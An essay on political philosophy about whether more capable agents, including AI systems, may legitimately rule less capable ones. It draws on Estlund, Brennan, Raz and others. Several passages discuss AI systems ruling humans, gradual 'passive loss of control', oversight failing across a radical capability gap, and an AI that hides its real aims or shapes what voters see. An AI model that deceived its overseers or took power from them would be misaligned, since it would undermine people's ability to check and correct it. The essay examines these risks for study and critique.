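# Rule by More Capable Agents over Less Capable Ones: Legitimacy and Stability

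## What does it mean for a more capable agent to rule a less capable one?

Rule by the more capable is an old proposal in political philosophy. Its defenders hold that whoever is best at getting things done should make decisions for everyone else. Plato wanted philosophers to govern the city for roughly this reason, and European empires used a version of the argument to justify governing distant peoples. Since about 2025, some writers have proposed giving parts of government to artificial intelligence (AI) on similar grounds. Philosophers call anything that can pursue aims an "agent", whether it is a person, an institution or a machine, so we can ask of all these cases whether a much more capable agent may legitimately rule a less capable one, and whether the arrangement would last.

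Arguments on the subject tend to conflate the claims that the more capable agent would rule better, that it has a right to rule, and that it will be able to stay in power.

Suppose an engineer moves to a fishing town whose harbour is run by an elected chair. She is better than anyone in town at nearly everything, and she would run the harbour better than the chair does. But nobody has appointed her, so she has no right to rule, and if she started giving orders the crews would force her to leave. Now suppose the town fairly elects her, and she neglects the harbour to build a bridge she has always wanted. She has the right to decide, but she decides worse than her predecessor did, and the voters will remove her in the spring. Or suppose she buys the only fuel depot, hires guards and runs the harbour for her own profit. Nobody chose her and everyone else is worse off, but she may well stay in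 charge for thirty years.

Her abilities are the same in each version, but what she wants, who authorised her and who can stop her all change. Only who can stop her depends much on her abilities, and even that depends mostly on the depot and the guards.

The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". In the online debate magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund asked "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to point out the step this inference leaves out.

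### Power, authority and legitimacy

Capability is how well an agent can achieve its aims across many kinds of task, including predicting and influencing others. The capability gap between two agents is the difference in their capability. This definition does not restrict what an agent's aims are, so a very capable agent can have terrible ones.

Power is the ability to get others to act as one wishes, even when they would rather not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* explains that power works through threats and offers, and that the people subject to it need not think well of whoever holds it. Rule is more organised, and means making decisions that bind others and being able to enforce them. Authority is a right to rule. A robber briefly has power over a shopkeeper but does not rule the shop or have any authority in it.

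In its thinnest form, a right to rule is only a moral permission to coerce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an army that occupies territory in a just war may have this permission, though the inhabitants may owe it no obedience and may be justified in trying to escape its control. In its thickest form, the right also obliges the ruled to obey because the ruler gave the command, whatever they think of the command itself. Governing a stranger requires much more than the thin right, which is enough to justify pulling them out of the path of a bus.

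The same entry separates experts from rulers. An expert gives people reasons to believe something, which they are free to reject, while a ruler claims to give them reasons to act, in the form of duties. Superior capability is an obvious reason to listen to someone as an expert, but it is harder to justify denying people the right to refuse.

Legitimacy is the moral standing that makes rule rightful. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) treat it as the answer to the question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Sociologists often use the word to mean the belief, among the ruled, that the rule is rightful. This is accepted legitimacy, and it can exist without moral legitimacy or be absent where moral legitimacy is present, since people can revere a ruler who has no right to rule and despise a government that does.

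How long rule lasts still depends heavily on whether people accept it as legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber thought that faith in a social order makes it more stable than self-interest or habit can. A ruler who is good enough at influencing people may be able to create that faith as well as benefit from it. The political theorist David Beetham proposed a stricter test, which is whether people's own standards would justify the arrangement, but a ruler able to reshape those standards could pass that too.

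Philosophers disagree about whether the ability to rule, the right to rule and just government are separate. Thomas Hobbes held that any body able to keep public order thereby deserves obedience, so the right to rule follows from the ability. John Rawls thought a government could be legitimate without being just, but that any just government was legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks a government can also be just without being legitimate, because a state with perfectly just laws still lacks legitimacy if it imposes them in the wrong way. It is therefore much harder to argue from good government to rightful government on Pettit's view than on Rawls's.

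Finally, an arrangement is stable if no party able to overturn it has reason to do so. Even a well-run tyranny can be stable, so stability doesn't make an arrangement good. The stronger agent is usually the one best able to overturn the arrangement, so its contentment may matter more to stability than the weaker agent's.

### Dominance, bargaining and getting what one wants

*Three Notions of "Power"*, an online forum post by John Wentworth, separates several meanings of "power" with stories about three men. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who brought gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012, when it had 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty was an English dairy farmer who lived through the smallpox wave of 1774, the year Louis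 XV of France died of the disease. During that wave, Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease that protects against smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner popularised the method.

Zhu Di had dominance, meaning that when he and his opponents clashed, they were the ones who backed down. Systrom had few people to command, but he had bargaining power, the ability to get things from people through trade, which is mostly a matter of money. Jesty had little of either and still got what he wanted. Wealth would not have helped him much, because most buyers could not tell the real method of preventing smallpox from the many fakes. Wentworth adds that this last kind of power has no single scale, because knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone reverse ageing, whereas money can be spent on many different things.

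Capability is closest to Jesty's kind of power, and rule is closest to Zhu Di's. A capable agent would have to take a further step to rule, and Wentworth doubts that very capable agents would bother. In his view, dominance is a crude device that evolved to spare animals damaging fights, and it scales badly because everything in a hierarchy waits on the attention of whoever is at the top. He thinks hierarchies could stop being stable if most economic activity passed to AI systems that coordinate in other ways.

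Readers of *Three Notions of "Power"* disagreed. One commented that dominance underlies defence, law and taxation, and is better understood as the credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents. Dominance in this sense is not specific to humans, and it is roughly what "enforce" means in the definition of rule. The disagreement is partly about the word, but Wentworth also allows that even a society of very capable agents might need one layer of force, a body that upholds property and contracts and otherwise leaves everyone alone. That layer would be enough to count as rule.

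Another commenter raised a case that fits none of this, in which a person drives a bulldozer over an anthill without noticing it. The driver does not rule the ants, trade with them, or even have a conflict with them in any ordinary sense. An agent far enough ahead of others may have no use for ruling them, and they would then face more serious problems than whether it has a right to rule.

### Bounded and radical gaps

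Whether the weaker agent can still judge the stronger one's performance matters more than the size of the capability gap between them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the gap bounded if the weaker agent can do this and radical if it cannot.

A central bank is the standard example of bounded rule by a more capable agent. Legislatures hand monetary policy to specialists partly because elected politicians are constantly tempted to stimulate the economy now and let inflation come later. Most legislators could not do the specialists' job, but they can see whether the bank met its inflation target, question its head in hearings with help from staff economists, and choose someone else when the post falls vacant. These checks also work independently of each other, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to testify.

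Rost mainly argues that such checks fail together under a radical gap because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what they see. Testimony is no use to a committee that cannot follow it. A target helps less if the agent understands better than its overseers how to influence the number. There is no sharp threshold, but past some point the overseers' own judgement is no longer enough. But overseers can borrow judgement, as the example of the staff economists shows, so the same gap may be radical for a legislator alone and bounded for one with good help.

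Merely believing in a capability gap can do some of the same damage. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that citizens normally authorise leaders conditionally, as rough equals, but asks of political advice from AI, "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" That probably overstates how readily people defer, since patients often ignore good doctors. Still, people who think they cannot check a judgment will stop trying, and then they have no way to learn that they could have.

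Calling the gap between agents "radical" might settle the moral question in advance. Rost evaluates arrangements by standards from democratic theory, such as whether citizens can understand and contest decisions, and an agent beyond anyone's understanding seems certain to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing partly fail on legitimacy. This only partly answers the concern, because every institution Rost lists is a bounded case. It seems safer to use "radical" to describe what the weaker side can check, and to argue separately about whether rule across such a gap could ever be rightful.

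### Where the question arises

Parents are far more capable than the young children they rule, but the gap closes, and closing it is a large part of a parent's job. Guardians are in a similar position over wards, such as adults whom a court has found unable to manage their own affairs, but that gap may never close. The gap between experts and citizens is usually bounded, and which of them is more capable depends on the subject. Empires claimed to be more capable than the peoples they ruled, but the superiority they could demonstrate was mostly military. The closest existing example of a radical gap is the one between humans and animals. A cow can suffer from bad farming, but it cannot assess a farmer's plans or propose different ones.

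AI adds two more relationships. In one, AI systems rule humans. This rule can be limited in scope. Rost considers a system far more capable than any human institution that holds one limited office, such as checking compliance with a treaty, while human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the office, and must renew it periodically. AI systems could also come to rule without seizing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the term "passive loss of control" for a future in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. This possibility is a concern throughout the debate about handing government to AI.

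In the other relationship, humans govern AI systems that are more capable than they are. Legislators who oversee central bankers already do something similar, but the gap in capability is limited and both groups live under the same laws. If the gap became radical, the AI systems being governed would be best able to overturn the arrangement.

### AI at the end of 2026

An AI system is aligned if it has the aims its makers or users intend it to have. Bengio and colleagues point out that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole, so an aligned system's aims are not necessarily everyone's. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Relative Superintelligence*, Pesce (2026) distinguishes this from superhuman ability in a single domain, which AI systems already have.

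AI has recently helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how often prime numbers occur. It dated from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September, the AI company OpenAI had solved another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once.

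Williams leaves open how far such ability extends beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Wentworth's post had used proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an ability distinct from others, such as reversing ageing. If abilities are that separate, a machine can be far ahead of everyone in mathematics and still have no general advantage in governing.

The Riemann proof also shows that people can verify a machine's work without being able to follow it. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and that is probably more Lean than humans had ever written. Mathematicians will spend months working out what is in it, but independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm the next day that it was correct. Pesce writes that "superhuman means unverifiable", and borrows from the programmer Steve Yegge the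 phrase "discernment horizon" for the point past which no human can verify a machine's output. The proof is a counterexample to the unqualified claim, so in mathematics the gap between people and machines is still bounded. Most government decisions can't be checked this way. Whether a tax reform was wise, for example, depends on what people wanted from it and on what would have happened without it.

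## Does knowing better give a right to rule?

The oldest argument for rule by the more capable is that they know better. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a badly governed city to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors dismiss anyone who does this as a star-gazer. The pilot stands for the philosopher, and Socrates would entrust the state only to philosophers who have matured through years of education.

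Plato also likened the philosopher to a doctor. Jowett's *Introduction and Analysis*, a nineteenth-century commentary, takes this to mean that philosophers shouldn't beg to rule, because sick people ought to go to the doctor. But a patient who goes to the doctor has agreed to treatment, while most people have never consented to their government. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that the patient's consent, more than the doctor's expertise, gives the doctor a right to operate.

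John Stuart Mill proposed something milder in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Most adults would have a vote, but educated people would have more than one. Mill wanted to cap the extra votes so that the educated could not outvote everyone else on their own. He wrote that when two people disagree, the wiser or better one "has a claim to superior weight", though it is hard to find out which one that is. Philosophers now use "epistocracy" for any system that gives more political power to those who know more, which includes both Plato's city and Mill's elections.

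### Three premises

Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises:

1. **Truth:** some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone made the decision.
2. **Knowledge:** a fairly small number of people know those standards better than everyone else.
3. **Authority:** their better knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Many democrats reject the truth premise, since nobody can be an expert on questions that have no answers. Estlund thinks rejecting it has implications we should not accept. People who campaigned for civil rights laws believed the laws were just, and if no law is more just than another, they were confused. Without the truth premise, there is also little to say for democracy except that it is fair. But flipping a coin between two candidates would be fair too, since everyone would equally have no influence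 on the result, and it would be much cheaper than an election. Most people would still object to the coin flip, presumably because they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than chance.

The knowledge premise also requires less than it seems to. It requires only that some people judge political questions better than others do, not that anyone is infallible or was born wise. Upbringing and schooling could easily produce such differences. The premise is compatible with the moral equality of persons, since people who believe in equal respect have never meant that everyone has equally good judgement.

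Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, was more sceptical that anyone has the knowledge rulers would need. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical skill, and that specialists usually have deep knowledge of only a narrow field. An expert on missiles has no special insight into how much risk of war a country should accept in return for better terms of peace. Dahl also doubted that a society could find wise guardians and keep them honest. He distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control over it. A patient who follows a doctor's advice, for example, is still free to change doctors.

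These are good reasons to distrust actual candidates for the job, but they don't refute the knowledge premise, which would require showing that everyone is equally good at politics. Estlund grants that premise and even assumes that the experts would act in as good faith as ordinary citizens do. He objects to the authority premise.

### From expert to boss

Suppose one religion is true and its teachings settle what the laws should be. If knowing better gives a right to rule, its believers may rule everyone else, including people who sincerely but mistakenly doubt it. Whether Catholics had a right to govern would then depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Estlund remarked in Cato Unbound that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

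This is the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund explains that the question "What makes you boss?" can have a satisfactory answer, so he is not objecting to bosses in general. But "Because I know best" is not a satisfactory answer, even when it is true.

To explain why, Estlund proposes a condition on all political power, the qualified acceptability requirement. Under it, one person has authority or legitimate coercive power over another only if there is a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, lists requirements of this kind among the standard answers to the claims of experts. The requirement doesn't call for actual consent, and some objections carry no weight. If someone rejects equal rights because they think their race should rule the others, their view is disqualified. But many mistaken views still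 qualify, so atheists can object to laws that rest on Catholic doctrine even if the Pope does know God's will.

Would-be expert rulers may be able to show that good government requires a particular policy, but they also have to show that they are the experts. Estlund thinks this will always be open to doubt from some qualified point of view, whoever they are. He concludes that giving some citizens more power can't be justified by claiming that they are politically wiser than others, a rule he calls "no invidious comparisons."

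Estlund never says exactly which views are qualified. He decides case by case, according to what his argument requires, and his critics have focused on this.

### Biases that come with education

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a difficult case for Estlund, because almost everyone agrees that education helps people govern. It would be strange to support better schools partly for that reason and then deny that their graduates had learned anything useful.

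Estlund answers that educated people differ from others in more than their education. If the people who sought education were more racist than the rest, even after receiving it, their racism could cancel out whatever they had learned, and a government that gave them extra votes might do worse. He calls this the demographic objection. One of his examples is the literacy tests that southern US states used until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By excluding poor Black citizens, the tests removed the perspective of people who had experienced a major form of injustice.

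In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan finds the example of literacy tests unfair, because officials designed them to be nearly impossible and had no interest in measuring literacy. That is true of the officials, but a sincere test might still have excluded many of the same people, because the same states had given them worse schools.

A defender of Mill could try to correct the bias by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matched the population by race, class and gender. If someone pointed out that the sample contained too few members of some religion, the defender could correct that too. But some biases, such as how racist people are, may be impossible to measure. Estlund calls these "latent" features. He also allows "conjectural" objections, in which someone suspects that the educated share some damaging trait but can't say what it is.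 Given how often privileged groups have governed badly, he thinks a reasonable person could have this suspicion, which would be enough to block Mill's scheme even if it were wrong.

Estlund applies the same rule to comparisons that many of his readers would like. Some people argue that victims of injustice should have more say because they understand justice better than others do. His argument rules this out too, because suffering might also bring some distortion that outweighs the insight. He is less sure of this result and leaves it open to revision.

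### A right not to be ruled incompetently

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) defends epistocracy without claiming that experts are entitled to anything. He imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. The first pays no attention to the trial, the second relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant were guilty, because the jurors exposed the defendant to a serious risk without taking proper care. It would still be unjust if the same jury had decided all its other cases well.

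Brennan draws the competence principle from this. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously damage their prospects, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that are made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. Government decisions can have all these effects, and citizens can't opt out, so the principle applies to police officers, judges and ministers. Brennan thinks it applies to voters too, because they have little reason to study the issues when a single vote hardly ever changes a result, and other people have to live with the government they choose.

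Brennan replaces the authority premise with an "anti-authority tenet": if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies *not* giving them power over others. He can therefore agree with Estlund that experts have no right to be bosses, and add that incompetent people don't have one either.

Brennan has in mind something like a driving test for voters. For the sake of argument, he concedes that any such test would fail Estlund's acceptability requirement, because reasonable people would disagree about what should be on it. Someone might think knowledge of economics was irrelevant in an election where one candidate threatened civil liberties. A voter who knew nothing about the candidates would fail the test, even if they sensibly voted the way a well-informed sister did.

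But Brennan argues that universal suffrage is more unjust than requiring voters to pass a good exam. The voting age is already a crude cutoff that excludes some competent seventeen-year-olds, and he considers this only a mild wrong. He thinks an exam would be about as unjust, and people could study for it. He compares letting everyone vote to enforcing jury verdicts even when we know the jurors were incompetent.

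The comparison with voting ages is the weakest part of this argument. Everybody is a child once, so the age limit treats people equally over a lifetime. An exam would permanently exclude some adults, probably more of them from groups with worse schooling. Brennan replies that the bad schooling would be unjust, not the exam, just as it isn't unjust to require surgeons to have medical degrees. But people from a poor district can get good treatment from a surgeon who grew up elsewhere. It is less clear that they would get good laws from an electorate with few of them in it.

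Brennan also admits that nobody knows whether exams would improve government. The party in power might rewrite the test to exclude its opponents. He suggests trying the idea in one US state first, preferably a relatively honest one such as New Hampshire.

Even if all this works, it only partly justifies rule by the more capable. The competence principle can be grounds for disqualifying rulers but not for appointing them. Brennan says it leaves open whether we should have bosses at all.

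### Does Estlund's test also defeat democracy?

Mulligan thinks no form of government could pass Estlund's test. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would also rule out every other plausible form. He thinks the demographic objection violates this constraint because we can easily raise it against democracy too. Ordinary electorates may have damaging traits that outweigh the benefits of consulting many people.

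Mulligan has more evidence for this than Estlund offers about the educated. The economist Bryan Caplan found that the American public, compared with economists, underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, overvalues jobs for their own sake and is too gloomy about the economy. Other researchers found that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. People can dispute how much these biases matter, but Estlund's test requires only that a reasonable person could think they matter a lot, and a reasonable person could.

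Estlund anticipated something like this. Under equal voting, he says, the majority rules the minority on each decision. Unequal voting adds a formal and permanent ranking of some people above others, which needs its own justification. Without one, we should remove the ranking, which leaves equal voting. Mulligan answers that if the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to coerce people, the default should be no government. He adds that officials and police officers already rule citizens who have little real control over them.

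Estlund's reply seems good enough to show that, once we have decided to have a government, it is fair to ask for an extra reason before ranking the citizens. But it doesn't show that democracy passes the acceptability requirement, which Estlund agrees it must. For that he relies on the claim that democracy is reasonably good at avoiding what he calls "primary bads", which Jay lists as war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Mulligan can ask why a conjectural doubt about that claim shouldn't count as well.

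Mulligan proposes a stricter definition of a reasonable objection. People could still be wrong, but they would need some evidence, so a suspicion that the educated have some unknown flaw would no longer count. Epistocracy could then be legitimate, though the new definition wouldn't show that it is. The definition would also stop epistocrats from dismissing democracy merely because voters are biased.

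Other critics point out that Estlund's test permits epistocracy, or government by a knowledgeable minority, in some extreme cases. Estlund disqualifies Nazi views, so in a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi, the few who aren't could claim to know better without meeting any qualified objection. How much the test rules out depends on who is disqualified, and Estlund says very little about that.

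The same critics also resist the authority premise for a reason that would hold even if everyone agreed on who the experts were. People may work harder to carry out decisions they helped make. Experts and voters would then be choosing from different sets of possible results, and the best law that experts can impose may do less good than a second-best law that the public willingly obeys. This argument applies only where taking part does make people more cooperative.

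### Crowds against experts

So far we have assumed that the wisest people would make the best decisions if everyone obeyed them. Aristotle doubted this. He compared a crowd's judgement to a dinner that many people contribute to, which can be better than one that a single person pays for.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the idea a mathematical form in the eighteenth century. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each voter decides independently and is more likely than not to be right. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Mulligan gives an example in which an enlightened despot is right 98% of the time and each voter only 52% of the time. The majority is more likely to be right than the despot once there are more than 2,633 voters.

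The theorem is just as powerful in the other direction. If each voter were right only 48% of the time, a majority of the same 2,633 people would be right in only about 2% of cases. Caplan's findings matter so much because random mistakes cancel out in a large crowd, but shared ones don't. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, add that it is a substantial assumption that voters do better than a coin. Campaigns spend heavily to influence voters, and there's no reason to think the better-funded side is usually correct.

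The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on a group's diversity than on its size. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group whose members think in different ways can solve problems better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The best problem-solvers tend to have similar training and get stuck in the same places, whereas someone with a different approach may see a way forward. Since it is hard to know in advance whose approach will be needed, she thinks it is safest to include everyone. Her argument draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

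Landa and Pevnick doubt that we can learn much about legislatures from the theorem. It applies to groups that already agree on which problem they are solving, while much of politics is about what the problems are. It also assumes that people recognise a better solution as soon as someone suggests it, so that bad suggestions do no harm, but in a parliament bad suggestions can become law.

Landemore's argument is more convincing about whom to consult than about who should decide. Experts who plan a bus route without asking the passengers will probably miss something, but they could ask the passengers and still make the decision themselves.

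### Elections as a way of finding good rulers

In most real democracies, citizens elect a few people who make laws for everyone, so these systems don't fit neatly on either side of this debate. Landa and Pevnick argue that these representatives clearly rule over other citizens, and that well-designed representative democracy is a form of epistocracy that avoids Estlund's objections.

They give two explanations of how elections could produce competent rulers. In the "treatment model", holding office makes people better at governing. A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide a law than a citizen's vote is to decide a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. Legislators who want to be re-elected also have reason to care about how the law affects voters. Both incentives are necessary, because power without accountability tempts people to serve themselves, and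 millions of people who share responsibility are hard to hold accountable. This could work even if all citizens were equally competent to begin with, so nobody has to accept an insulting comparison.

In the "selection model", some candidates are better than others, and voters gradually find the better ones by removing those who do badly. A hidden bias among officials should eventually show up in the results, and voters can then look for candidates without it. An exam provides no such correction. Landa and Pevnick point out that regular turnover wouldn't be enough by itself. If an IQ test every four years decided who could vote, the electorate would change, but people would still have good reason to dispute the test.

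Voters in this system need relatively little knowledge. They have to know whether the economy is doing badly, but not how to fix it. Landa and Pevnick accept that this gives voters limited control. Suppose voters ask their representatives to reduce racial differences in wealth as far as possible, and the gap narrows somewhat. Without a lot of expertise, voters can't tell whether their representatives did as much as possible or quietly pursued something else. Elections may therefore keep government above some minimum standard without making it as good as it could be. Landa and Pevnick also say that many existing democracies lack the institutions needed to make even this limited control work well.

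If they are right, knowledge is a smaller part of the case for government than Plato thought. It helps explain why representative government is worth having, but the representatives' right to decide still depends on the voters who chose them and can remove them.

### When the one who knows better is a superintelligence

Some of these objections rest on human limits. Dahl's complaint that specialists know only their own subject wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, and his worry about honesty would become a question about alignment. Landemore's argument would also be weaker. Hong and Page assume that no single problem-solver always finds the best answer, but a machine might come close to always finding it, or might run many copies of itself that think in different ways.

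Condorcet's theorem holds up better. If the despot were right 99.99% of the time instead of 98%, about 8,600 voters, the population of a small town, could match it. But the voters have to think independently, and they wouldn't if most of them asked the same AI system for advice. Somebody also has to reduce each question to two options before the crowd can vote on it, and a much more capable agent would probably have its greatest advantage at that stage.

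The expert/boss fallacy would still be a fallacy if the experts knew far more than any human, because Estlund already supposes that they know best and act in good faith.

Estlund's acceptability requirement is more complicated, because it depends on what people can reasonably doubt. Brennan observes that nobody could reasonably object to a voter exam if indisputable evidence showed that it identified competent people. An AI system could earn that acceptance wherever people can check its work, as in mathematics, but politics offers fewer checks. Estlund suspects that educated people share some undetected bias, and people could easily have a similar suspicion that the system has some undetected aim. The wider the gap in capability, the harder it would be for them to rule this out. Mulligan would want them to produce some evidence for the suspicion first, but if the gap were radical, they would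 be badly placed to find any.

A large enough gap in competence might instead override the objection. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, takes this possibility seriously, since we deny children the vote partly because adults would do much better. He suggests, though, that the people who lose power must also fall below some threshold of competence, so a competent adult doesn't become open to interference because someone more competent comes along. But he also notes that a vote is a share of power over other people, so the right to one is weaker than the right to run one's own life. He adds that rulers can stand above others without having extra votes, if they make laws that don't apply to them. An AI system with a single vote could be in that position.

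Landa and Pevnick's defence of elections would be harder to sustain if the ruler were a superintelligence. It depends on rulers who want to stay in office, rivals who could replace them and results that voters can judge. A superintelligence might not care about re-election, might have no comparable rival and might influence what voters see.

Brennan's competence principle may be the most useful of these arguments to someone who wants AI to rule. Brennan defends the principle by appealing to undue risk, and what counts as undue depends partly on the alternatives. So the standard of competence may rise as the alternatives improve, even though the principle seems to set a fixed one. A jury doesn't become incompetent just because a better jury exists, but a surgeon who used the methods of 1850 would be negligent today. If AI systems could make much safer political decisions, people might start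 to call human voters negligent too. That would be a reason to take power away from the voters, but anyone who wanted to give it to the AI would still have to explain what gives the AI the right to rule.

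## Can good results justify a ruler whose reasoning cannot be checked?

People often follow instructions without knowing the reasons for them. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack on a flight, and the only doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation but can tell someone else how to do it. Daniel Viehoff, who gives this example in *Authority and Expertise*, thinks the helper ought to follow the doctor's orders, and to do so because the doctor gave them. If good results can justify obedience here, perhaps they can also justify it in politics.

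### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He answers that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. He sets two conditions. The first, the normal justification thesis, is that people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The second, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself.

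The doctor on the plane meets both conditions. The helper already has reason to save the passenger and is much more likely to succeed by obeying the doctor than by guessing, and hardly anyone needs to choose their own method of resuscitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contrasting case, in which government psychologists could pick better friends for a man named Alf than he would pick himself. It might still be better for Alf to choose his own.

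Raz also holds that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons behind it, so people shouldn't weigh those reasons again before they obey. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the benefits against the risks, so members would gain little from having a board if they kept weighing them again themselves.

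Raz's theory suits expert rulers in some ways. It doesn't require people to consent to an authority or understand its reasons. The authority may not even have to be human, since Raz compares obedience to relying on alarm clocks and speed limiters. But his theory gives most governments less authority than they claim. A law on medicines may bind people who know less about dangerous drugs than the lawmakers do, but it may not if it mainly serves the drug companies. An expert pharmacologist might have no duty to obey the law even if it is a good one.

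Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the benefit people get from obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority over them. Clients may do better if they follow a financial adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser has no standing to demand that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another case, from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory, and he accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else. George best serves his own reasons by taking their orders, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. One proposed repair is that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for the duties it imposes.

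Raz added another requirement, which matters more for rulers whose reasoning nobody can check. In a passage that Placani quotes, he writes that someone can be an authority only if their subjects can know that the two conditions are met. Otherwise, people would obey the right authority only by luck. A ruler could therefore improve everyone's life and still lack authority if nobody could know that it met the conditions. Placani doubts that people can know this even about ordinary authorities, since what the right reasons require is often vague.

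### Recognising the right expert

Viehoff argues that people must be able to recognise an expert authority because its purpose is to make up for their own unreliability. It does nothing for people who are as bad at recognising the expert as they are at judging the question. Experts make mistakes too, so he thinks people usually have to be quite a bit better at recognising the expert than at judging the question themselves.

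How much better depends on how bad the advice is when they choose wrongly. Suppose someone deciding alone is right 60% of the time, and a real expert is right 90% of the time. If fake experts are always wrong, this person has to pick the real one more than two-thirds of the time to do better than deciding alone. If fake experts are right half the time, picking the real one just over a quarter of the time is enough. Viehoff's condition therefore seems too strict where bad advice is merely useless, and about right where it is harmful. A very capable agent that only pretended to share people's aims could give very harmful advice.

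Experts are harder to recognise in politics than in medicine. A doctor's instructions for saving a passenger matter only if there is reason to save the passenger, but governments claim to settle what people should do, all things considered. Parents, for example, have to send their children to school whatever they think of schooling. Political experts would therefore need good moral judgement, and people can't assess that the way they assess most skills. Someone who can't make shoes can still feel whether a pair fits, and people who disagree about medicine can agree on which doctor's patients recover. But people have to rely on their own moral views to judge someone's record of moral decisions. In a divided society, they would pick different experts, and no single expert would have authority over most of them.

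Perhaps people could recognise the expert by some other mark. Young children benefit from obeying their parents without knowing that their parents have better judgement. Viehoff doubts that such a mark would stay reliable in politics, because ambitious people would acquire it without the expertise. People who didn't know why the mark mattered would have no reason to stop relying on it. A safety certificate for AI systems could lose its value in the same way if most people trusted it without knowing what the tests measured.

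Experts could still have a more modest role. Suppose an office already has authority for some other reason, such as the need to coordinate. People are then better off if someone reliable holds it, even if they can't tell who is reliable, as long as whoever makes the appointment can. A good record might therefore be a reason to appoint an AI system to an office, but the office's authority would have to come from somewhere else.

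### The argument from results

Someone who cares only about results may think it doesn't matter whether a ruler's reasoning can be checked. Suppose a ruler halved the number of children who die each year and kept the peace for fifty years. People who rejected this ruler because they couldn't understand the ruler's reasoning would be letting other people's children die. Existing governments already rely on reasoning that almost no citizen follows, such as the economic models behind a national budget, and few people think this makes them illegitimate.

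According to a related family of theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "functionalist", some goals, such as safety or basic justice, are urgent enough to justify a state's rule even without its subjects' consent. Functionalists argue that if consent were necessary, people could reject a perfectly just state for selfish or perverse reasons. The philosopher A. John Simmons replies with an example in which one state annexes part of another against its will and then governs it well. Many people would still object to the annexation. Functionalists can answer that it seems wrong only because real annexations bring injustice and violence, and we find it hard to imagine one that doesn't.

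Rost considers the appeal to results the strongest case for government by AI, but argues that it leads to a regress. People who judge a ruler by results need a measure of success and a way to know whether that measure is sound. If the capability gap is radical, the ruler may be the only one who can tell.

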